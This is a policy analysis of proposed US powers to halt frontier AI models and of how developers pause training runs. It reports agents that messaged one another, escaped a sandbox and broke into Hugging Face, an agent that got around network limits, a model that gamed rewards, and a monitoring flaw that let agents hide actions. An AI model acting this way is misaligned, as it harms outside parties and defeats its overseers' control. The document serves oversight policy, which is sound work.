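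Nobody appears to have published a measured estimate of the harm the suspension caused. The most concrete figure concerns defensive security work. InfoQ reported that Mythos had found 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, but that does not show how many went unrepaired because of the order. Legion claimed that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive, as Thubron reported in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, but it is hard to see how a firm could have come to depend so heavily on a model that had been on sale for three days. A long ban could have been very expensive for Anthropic, which had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to sell shares to the public. The actual ban was short, and the company could keep selling its older models.

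The damage to allies' trust may last longer. The partial release of 26 June favoured American institutions, and four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for Glasswing's foreign partners. European officials told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. If they act on that, more frontier models will come from developers the Commerce Department can't send such a letter to.

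## Halting powers proposed in the United States and what courts would allow

The Commerce Department had to treat using Anthropic's models as an export in order to halt them in June 2026. Members of Congress have since proposed several ways to let officials halt a model because it is dangerous, though none had become law by early December. The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives in July. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use, but only in an emergency. A developer could therefore fail its outside assessor's review for months without facing a halt.

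### What counts as an emergency

Section 8 applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of three kinds:

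- the model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending". It sets no probability or test score, so it has the same gap as the harm thresholds in xAI's and OpenAI's policies. Lawyers could dispute whether a 1 percent chance of a billion-dollar attack is "material". If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, officials must apply them in a technical assessment before the Secretary makes the finding. But nothing requires the Secretary to publish any, so a Secretary who wanted more discretion could choose not to.

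The definition would only partly settle the June dispute over whether it mattered that weaker models could match Fable 5's output. The bill excludes harm from information that people can find elsewhere, unless the other source is also a foundation model, so a rival's chatbot would not count. Anthropic could still argue that help from a rival's model is "publicly available" under the first item on the list.

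### From a warning to an order

The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organization, an outside assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The requirement would cover companies that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The assessor would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it decides that a model falls short of that standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

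The assessor has good reason to make that referral because it loses its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient repair. It is also immune from most lawsuits over a disaster, so it need not fear being bankrupted by a misjudgment. The Secretary can act without a referral, including against smaller developers that have no such assessor.

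Before issuing an order, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the fault and be heard. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary can issue a provisional order first, but must explain the urgency in writing and give the developer that chance promptly afterwards. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger, both of which Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic omitted.

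The following hypothetical timeline assumes the bill is law in 2027 and an assessor finds that a new model, already on sale, gives amateurs usable help with a pathogen.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Time limit in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The assessor decides that the risk is imminent | It has 72 hours to refer the matter |
| 4 March | It refers the matter to the Secretary | |
| 5 March | The Secretary notifies the developer, which proposes a filter that officials think too weak | No minimum notice period |
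| 8 March | The Secretary serves a provisional order, and sales stop | The order lapses by 22 April |
| 11 March | Congressional committees receive a copy | 3 days after the order |
| 18 March | The developer applies for a hearing | 10 days after service |
| 17 April | The Secretary upholds the order after the hearing | 30 days after the application |
| 21 April | The Secretary issues a final order | It must come while the provisional order is in force, and lapses on 20 July |
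| 22 April | The developer sues | The judge must set a schedule by 2 May |
| 1 June | The developer repairs its filters and applies for release | The Secretary has 14 days to answer |
| 15 June | The Secretary lifts the order | Compulsory once the developer has met the conditions |

The model is off sale for 99 days. The developer could have shortened the first stage by applying for a hearing the day it received the order. The Secretary would then have had to rule by 7 April, and the provisional order would have lapsed a week later, after 37 days instead of 45.

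If the Secretary has not ruled on the hearing by 22 April, the provisional order lapses, and the Secretary can neither make it final nor issue another on the same facts. Under an FDA clinical hold, by contrast, a drug trial stays stopped until the agency answers. The FRONTIER Act's approach protects companies from slow officials, but it could also let a dangerous model go back on sale because an official missed a deadline. When the developer applies for release, however, the order stays in force even if the Secretary fails to answer within the 14 days.

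The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions where necessary. The Secretary need not publish provisional orders, so the public might not know why the model had become unavailable.

### Review, penalties and the June precedent

At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary appoints, also decides the outcome. No court may review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional grounds. In the timeline, a judge could not consider an ordinary objection, such as weak evidence, until 44 days after sales stopped. An order as short as Anthropic's suspension would end before a judge could consider such an objection.

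After a final order, the developer can sue only in the federal district court in Washington. Suing does not pause the order, and the judge may overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A challenge under that standard can succeed, as in *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, where the judge relied on it to block the first drilling moratorium within weeks.

A company that defied an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, so 90 days of forbidden sales could cost $900 million. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would also bind affiliates, successors and anyone who knowingly helped evade it, and it would normally cover modified versions of the model and some derived models.

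Another clause would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent a repeat of June, because a later Secretary could again cite foreign military intelligence instead of a catastrophe and keep using export controls. The clause also covers actions based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, so a court could consider whether officials had reasons other than the one they stated. The company would then have to prove what those reasons were, which is difficult when officials have written down very little.

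### What critics want changed

Obernolte argued that the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI judged the sponsors' June draft harmful on balance because it would have overridden so many state laws. But he called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

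King supports the bill but points out two gaps. First, a company needs a licensed assessor only if it passes both the revenue and the spending threshold, so a laboratory that had spent far more than $10 billion but sold nothing would not need one. Second, officials could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but never lower it. The second gap is more serious for a halting power, because if a developer trained an equally dangerous model with less computation than the threshold, the Secretary could not use section 8 against it.

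Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations and to the limits on state law. The July bill would bar states from imposing new risk disclosure, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the bill targets statutes like those of California, New York and Illinois. None of those states can halt a model, so the bill would not take any halting power from them, though their disclosure rules might produce the evidence for a federal order.

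A forum post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, notes that a single line in the act's definitions creates the under secretary who must license the assessors and write most of the rules. Three sets of those rules are due within 180 days. The mine safety agency took nearly 13 years to write regulations for its power over repeat offenders, so the deadline is sensible, but a new office may find it hard to meet.

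The emergency trigger may be the bill's largest weakness. Another post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, observes that three of the bill's four kinds of "critical safety incident" need not involve any harm, yet the government could act only on large events. A developer must report stolen weights, for example, but the theft alone would not justify an order. Inadequate safeguards alone would not justify one either. When an assessor recommends repairs, the developer has 14 days to say what it will do, and the assessor then judges whether that is enough. The bill fines a company that refuses access or files no response, but sets no fine for one that responds on time and leaves its safeguards inadequate.

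On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would narrow this gap by allowing corrective orders for inadequate risk reduction, even without an imminent catastrophe. Of all the federal proposals, this comes closest to tying an order to a failed safety standard. Much would depend on how the final text defined "inadequate". The July bill's test, which weighs benefits against catastrophic risks, leaves a great deal to the assessor's judgement. A company would have far more reason to contest that judgement if it could lead to an order.

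The outline would also let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan would add audits and disclosures for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

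### A kill switch, a judge and a ban

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

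TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reported that a shutdown order could follow a loss of control, or unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The FRONTIER Act sets higher thresholds but applies them to possible future harm. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported a penalty of up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. It also quoted Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who argued that no existing law guarantees that companies can shut their systems down.

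The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. It covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, and one of the models involved was unreleased. The sponsors presumably wanted to avoid penalising companies for finding faults in the laboratory. They could still do that and cover the break-in if the bill exempted a test only while its effects stayed inside it. The FRONTIER Act avoids this gap by covering internal use, though the Secretary would have had to find that the agents threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion in property.

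Anthropic has its own draft bill, the AEGIS Act, which Reuters described in October, citing Politico. Its casualty and damage thresholds match the FRONTIER Act's, and outside evaluators would likewise have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The main difference is that only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the government needs the ability to "block or deter dangerous deployments". Anthropic has just lost its best product because of a letter, so it has an obvious interest in requiring a judge's approval for future suspensions. That doesn't make the requirement a bad idea, and it would protect Anthropic's competitors equally.

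Senate negotiators were working on another draft in September. It would give developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have and that nobody had published a text.

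The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes furthest. It would immediately pause advanced development and ban the release of superintelligence. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the bill's criteria for superintelligence, including the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents have already entered a secured system without permission, so the ban could cover some existing models unless a model must meet all the criteria.

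| Proposal | When could the government act? | Who would decide? | What could it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | When a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Suspend or restrict training, release or internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | After a loss of control, or unintended conduct causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Secretary of Homeland Security | Order a slowdown or shutdown |
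| Anthropic's AEGIS Act | When there is an imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Suspend a model |
| Senate negotiators' draft | When it judges a model unsafe | The government, subject to challenge in court | Block a release |
| AI Safety Board bill | From 45 days before release | The board | Examine the model |
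| Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act | When the standards institute NIST tests a model | NIST would lead the process | Test and verify models |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Immediately | Congress, then a new agency | Pause all advanced development and bar superintelligence |
| ControlAI's licences | Before the licensed activity begins | A licensing authority | Refuse permission |

Opponents have blocked the Safety Board bill, which would have given officials time to examine a model before its public release. Warner's proposal shares its name with a separate outline that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released in November. ControlAI, a campaign group, is the only one of these to propose conditional permits as the normal way to govern the most powerful models.

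### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November and will hold at least 259 House seats and a 56–44 Senate majority when the new Congress meets in January. Lieu, who will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat, wanted his bill passed before then. If Congress does not pass these bills by 3 January, they expire and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz, who led the Senate talks with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, will lose control of the Senate's agenda.

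The majorities are large, but Democrats would still need Republican votes to pass most bills or override a veto by President Trump. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto with every member voting takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry and prefers companies to police themselves, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

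The Associated Press found no consensus among lawmakers on the main ideas or on whether federal law should override state law. But some Republicans have proposed ways to slow AI. In a September poll, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, saw "real dealmaking potential".

A narrow emergency power probably has the best chance of passing. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, and Trump's own Commerce Department has already halted two models, so his administration can hardly object to the power in principle. It may object to the limits, since the bill would require hearings, deadlines and stated reasons. Trahan's stronger version looks harder to pass while Trump is president, particularly without Obernolte's support.

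### Free speech and prior restraint

The First Amendment is the least predictable obstacle. American courts are most hostile to prior restraints, which are official orders that prevent speech before it happens. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's claim that publication would harm national security. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it struck down a film-licensing scheme and held that under any such scheme the censor must go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof, and any restraint before the court rules must be brief.

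If these rules applied to a model, section 8 would be hard to defend, because the Secretary would not have to go to court and the company would have to wait for a final order before raising most objections. The bill does let courts hear claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority, violates the Constitution. That wording clearly covers a challenge to the statute. It is less clear whether it covers a claim that a particular order suppressed protected speech, though courts rarely read a law as barring constitutional claims unless its wording is explicit.

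Courts have not settled whether free-speech protections apply to AI systems. In 1999, a federal appeals panel in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* held that an export-licensing rule for encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint, but the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida, in a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, declined at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

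The *Corley* reasoning suggests that the government would do best with an order aimed at what a model does. An order to stop an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers should survive, because the break-in doesn't express an opinion. An order against a model that explains how to grow a pathogen is closer to censorship, because the danger lies in what people read. The government would still have a limited precedent in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge blocked a magazine article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped that case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on the judge's reasoning.

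A developer would have a stronger speech claim over published weights than over an online service, since publishing a file looks much more like publishing a book. Its claim against a halt to training would probably be weaker, because nobody outside the company is receiving anything yet. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict particular uses or channels of access, and a careful official would use that option, because blocking a model's answers about pathogens while leaving the rest available suppresses far less speech than removing the whole model.

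### Due process

Companies have the right to a fair procedure before the government takes their property or stops them from doing something they are legally entitled to do. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the private interest, the risk of error and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and the government's interest. In an emergency, the government may act first and hold the hearing afterwards.

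The closest precedent for section 8 is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld a power to halt surface mining before any hearing when an inspector found an imminent danger to the public. However, mine operators could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could wait up to 30 days for a ruling and might lose a large share of its customers in that time. The Court has allowed longer delays. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), it accepted up to 90 days between a suspended bank official's request for a hearing and the decision. But that official already faced criminal charges, which gave some independent assurance that the suspension was justified, and a halt based on a disputed test would have no such assurance.

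Section 8 would probably pass this test, because it requires reasons, access to the evidence and a hearing at which the Secretary bears the burden of proof. Its weakest point is that the Secretary judges an order the Secretary issued. The Supreme Court has often let agencies both investigate and decide cases, but an independent hearing officer would cost little and remove the objection.

The Sanders-Casar pause would not require individual hearings, because the Constitution does not normally entitle each company to argue its own case when Congress passes a general rule for a whole industry. The Supreme Court applied this principle to a general increase in property valuations in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915). The pause would be much more vulnerable to a free speech challenge, because it would stop a great deal of harmless work to prevent some dangerous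 work.

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants accused of securities fraud are entitled to a jury when the government seeks fines, so the SEC could not impose those fines in its own proceedings. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by having the attorney general sue to collect its fines. If the Department of Homeland Security imposed the Kill Switch Act's daily penalties itself, companies would cite *Jarkesy*, though courts have not settled how far the ruling applies beyond fraud.

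### How clearly Congress must delegate

Congress can let an official make decisions if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. This standard is lenient. The Supreme Court has struck down laws for failing it only in 1935, and in 2025 it rejected such a challenge to a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. The FRONTIER Act should easily meet the standard because its definition of catastrophic risk includes specific numbers and three kinds of incident. According to early accounts, the Senate draft would let officials block any model they judged "unsafe". It would be more vulnerable to a challenge if the final text gave no further guidance.

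Halts based on old statutes would be much harder to justify in court. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could use existing law to restructure electricity generation. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have interpreted statutes without deferring to the agency's reading. These cases make it harder to defend halting a leading company's main product on the theory that using it is an export. Section 8 expressly names development, deployment and internal use, so a company could hardly argue that Congress had not meant to cover them.

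### Which designs look safest

Anthropic's draft looks most likely to survive a court challenge, because a judge must rule before a model is halted and the government has to prove its case. That meets most of the *Freedman* conditions, even if courts eventually treat models as speech. The process can also be quick, since federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, without hearing the other side if the emergency is serious enough. But a judge has no means of testing the model and would depend on the Commerce Department's evidence, at least at first.

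The FRONTIER Act is nearly as safe from due process and delegation challenges but more vulnerable to free-speech challenges. Congress could fix most of that weakness by keeping the Secretary's provisional order but requiring the government to bring it before a court within, say, 14 days. The model would still stop at once, and a judge would review the evidence a month earlier than in the hypothetical case. Trahan's corrective order could work the same way, though skipping a prior hearing would be harder to justify because an inadequate safeguard is not always an emergency.

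The Kill Switch Act would probably survive most challenges because it responds to conduct, but it covers too little. Requiring a licence for every powerful model carries the most legal risk. If courts treated models as speech, the requirement would be a classic prior restraint, and it would need strict deadlines and narrow criteria for the licensing authority to survive. It would be no more suspect than a reactor licence if courts treated models as products. A legislature that doesn't know which view courts will adopt would do better to regulate measurable functions, such as breaking into computers, and use narrower restrictions for what a model may say.

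All of the halting powers would also be easier to defend in court if officials published their test methods beforehand. Developers would have fair warning, and a judge could check whether officials had followed their own methods without deciding how dangerous the model was. The FRONTIER Act already requires the Secretary to apply any published methods before making a finding, so Congress would only need to make publication mandatory.

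## Stopping a training run

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development as well as its release. Nobody has tested that power on a training run, but OpenAI and Anthropic stopped several of their own runs in 2026 and later restarted most of the work.

### What happens to the run

To stop a run, engineers save a checkpoint and free the chips, which can then sit idle or do other work, such as serving customers. Engineers can later resume from that checkpoint, or from an earlier one if the model has learned something bad. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was gaming its rewards during reinforcement learning, for instance by adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks that had taught the model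 this, and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the behavior began.

Shutting down a whole model is harder because a laboratory keeps many copies. OpenAI had to do this in July, after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. By 23 July its staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. Four days later it found another checkpoint from the same family still in use, according to its technical report on the incident. The company had deactivated and encrypted the model and barred its researchers from using it. A developer under a government order would also need a complete list of its copies, and a regulator would have trouble checking that list from outside.

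### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test that required them to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do. In May, agents in training runs had begun leaving messages for one another in a service that supplied them with software. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity from ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked the software service offline. OpenAI cut off their access, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

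The next day, agents found another way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to find material that would help them with the test. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended.

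An order that stopped only training would have left this test running. OpenAI also had a warning two weeks before the attack, and it concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. A fixed rule might have helped, such as one requiring OpenAI to stop any test in which agents communicate without permission until engineers can explain how they did it. But OpenAI made repairs in early July and then restarted too soon, so the rule would also have needed a strict condition for restarting.

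### Stopping one activity and leaving the others

A developer can stop pre-training, reinforcement learning, evaluation or internal use separately. Reinforcement learning requires inference (running the model to produce answers), because the model has to attempt tasks before anyone can score its attempts. Stopping all inference with a model therefore stops its reinforcement learning too, but staff can keep using the model if the developer stops only reinforcement learning.

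| Activity stopped | What can continue | Examples from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Reinforcement learning on existing models, tests, internal use and sales | Possibly part of OpenAI's September pause |
| Reinforcement learning | Pre-training, tests, internal use and sales | OpenAI's latest models intended for release, and Anthropic's higher-risk training environments |
| Evaluation | Training, internal use and sales | ExploitGym at OpenAI, and cyber tests of unreleased models at Anthropic |
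| Internal use | Pre-training, and sales of models already released | OpenAI's research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access |

OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear whether the company paused pre-training. In September it paused "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The phrase "with tool-use" may apply only to inference or to all three activities. If it applies to all three, pre-training could have continued, because a model learning to predict text doesn't use tools. OpenAI later said that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference and did not mention pre-training, which slightly favours this second reading. A government ordering a pause would have to specify whether it covers pre-training.

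An order can also stop too much, since a developer usually needs to run the model to show that it has fixed the fault. In August OpenAI kept some smaller training runs and evaluations going so that it could check its safeguards before starting the largest run. It also moved safety research into its more secure computing environment ahead of other work. A freeze on training would have to allow such work, with limits on the tools and networks the model could access.

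### How the 2026 pauses ended

OpenAI's first pause covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and lasted two weeks. The pause "did not halt all research", and work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI held its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until it had put new security requirements in place, then restarted the run on 28 August. On 1 September some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

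Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments, the sets of tasks and software in which a model practises, for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect models that probed or tried to escape them. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review and others a better classifier.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said in mid-August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic paused particular environments, not whole models, but they show that the word "pause" alone doesn't specify what has stopped. The forum commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* pointed out that neither company had paused fully. Anthropic had just released Fable 5.1, and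 OpenAI was about to release Astra.

OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were confused about whether it was supposed to. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Under the procedure OpenAI had described in August, staff who received a highest-priority alert were expected to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If that procedure applied here, stopping the run took about five times as long as it allowed.

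OpenAI decided never to resume training that model. It required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming before it resumed training the others. It then had AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI repaired them. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

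The 11 days seem to be counted from the incident itself. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI decided on 25 September to halt development, so the wider pause may have lasted only six days. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after training resumed.

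These episodes are good evidence that a developer can stop reinforcement learning for days or weeks and then continue, but weak evidence that a government could make it do so. Both companies reported on their own pauses, chose what to stop and decided when they had done enough to restart. They were also under public pressure and preparing to sell shares, so they had reasons to look careful. A company that opposed an order would have a strong incentive to claim too early that its repairs were finished.

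No one required the companies to pause. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration about delaying Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). When OpenAI paused again in September, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Anthropic wants a lawful and verifiable mechanism for pacing the whole industry, but these pauses were not designed to meet those standards.

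### What a pause costs

OpenAI said that securing its research had "incurred great cost", but its August announcement did not give a sum or the number of chips affected. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million, but that excludes the pause. A rough estimate of the pause itself needs the number of chips, a rental price and the time they stand idle:

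cost = chips × price per chip-hour × hours

Suppose a two-week pause idles 100,000 chips that would rent for $2 an hour each. Over those 336 hours, the lost computing is worth 100,000 × $2 × 336 = $67.2 million. If the developer finds useful work for half the chips, the loss falls to $33.6 million.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, projected that the largest possible training run in 2030 might need a data centre with computing power equal to tens of millions of H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. At the same assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, idling 10 million H100s for two weeks (336 hours) would cost $6.72 billion, which is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars he expected such a project to cost.

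Delayed sales may cost a developer more than idle chips. If a new model would bring in $10 billion a year, a two-week delay would lose $10 billion × 14/365, or about $384 million, unless customers buy later. A pause during training may not delay the release if the developer can use the time for tests it would have needed anyway.

The safeguards required to end a pause continue to use computing power after the run resumes. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the inference it monitors. Over 70 days, that equals the computing used for 14 days of the monitored inference. A developer might therefore accept a short halt but object most strongly to a condition for lifting it that adds to the computing needed for every later run.

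### What a regulator would have to see

To enforce a halt, a regulator needs to know that a run exists, what the developer is doing in it, and whether it has stopped. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposed reports and checks in a paper he wrote in September 2024 and posted online in July 2025. His proposal built on the notices about large training runs and data centres that the United States then required under an order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

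With advance notice, the regulator would know when and where a large run will start and how much computing it will use. It still wouldn't know about runs that developers fail to report, or what the model will be able to do. Belfield assumed that the few companies able to train frontier models would do so only once or twice a year. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than its systems could vet them. A notice filed before such a run would soon be out of date, so the developer would also have to report important changes to the tasks and tools.

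A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Nuclear operators already write them. Belfield suggests that an AI developer's case should cover the capabilities and risks it expects, its security and its testing plans. The regulator can then see what the developer is relying on. OpenAI's safety case for the September run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, and OpenAI said it stopped the run because of the gap in its controls. A regulator could also use a failed assumption as a trigger for stopping a run, and the failure would be easier to prove than most claims about a model's capabilities. But reviewing the safety case beforehand would not have revealed the gap, because the people who wrote it did not know the gap existed.

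Hold points would pause a training run at agreed stages until the developer or an outside tester had checked the model. Checks during training can reveal bad habits early enough to undo them, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview, but can also miss them. Anthropic did not discover how prone Claude Sonnet 3.7 was to gaming its rewards until late in training. In other cases, its automated monitors correctly flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

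The evidence so far comes from the developer. Cloud providers could independently report who rented a large number of chips and for how long, but they would have no such information about a developer that owns its data centres. Sales records show where chips went. Power records would make a very large site hard to hide, since the 2030 data centre Belfield describes would draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. None of these records shows what the chips are computing.

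Belfield would add regular usage reports. One way to look for unreported runs, which Shavit proposed in 2023, is to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with such a run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects trade secrets. The method would help to confirm a complete shutdown, but it would be little help with a freeze on training alone, because chips moved from training to serving customers would be just as busy. Reinforcement learning would be especially hard to spot from outside, since much of it consists of running the model, as customers do.

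To tell the two apart, an inspector would probably need access to the company's systems. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tried a limited version of this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The researchers worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. This suggests that even a short visit can reveal faults a company has missed, and that an inspector shouldn't assume the company's logs are complete.

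The visit was still far from a government inspection. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got only a summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reported that OpenAI said it had since repaired the flaws affecting the safeguards on its released products, but that the evaluators had not verified this. Companies worry that visiting evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. A statute could address this with confidentiality rules and penalties, and it could give inspectors the right to return and check the repairs.

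In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI itself asked California to go further than SB 53 does now and require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation. That would give the state some evidence from before release, though the developer would still collect it.

### From notification to approval in advance

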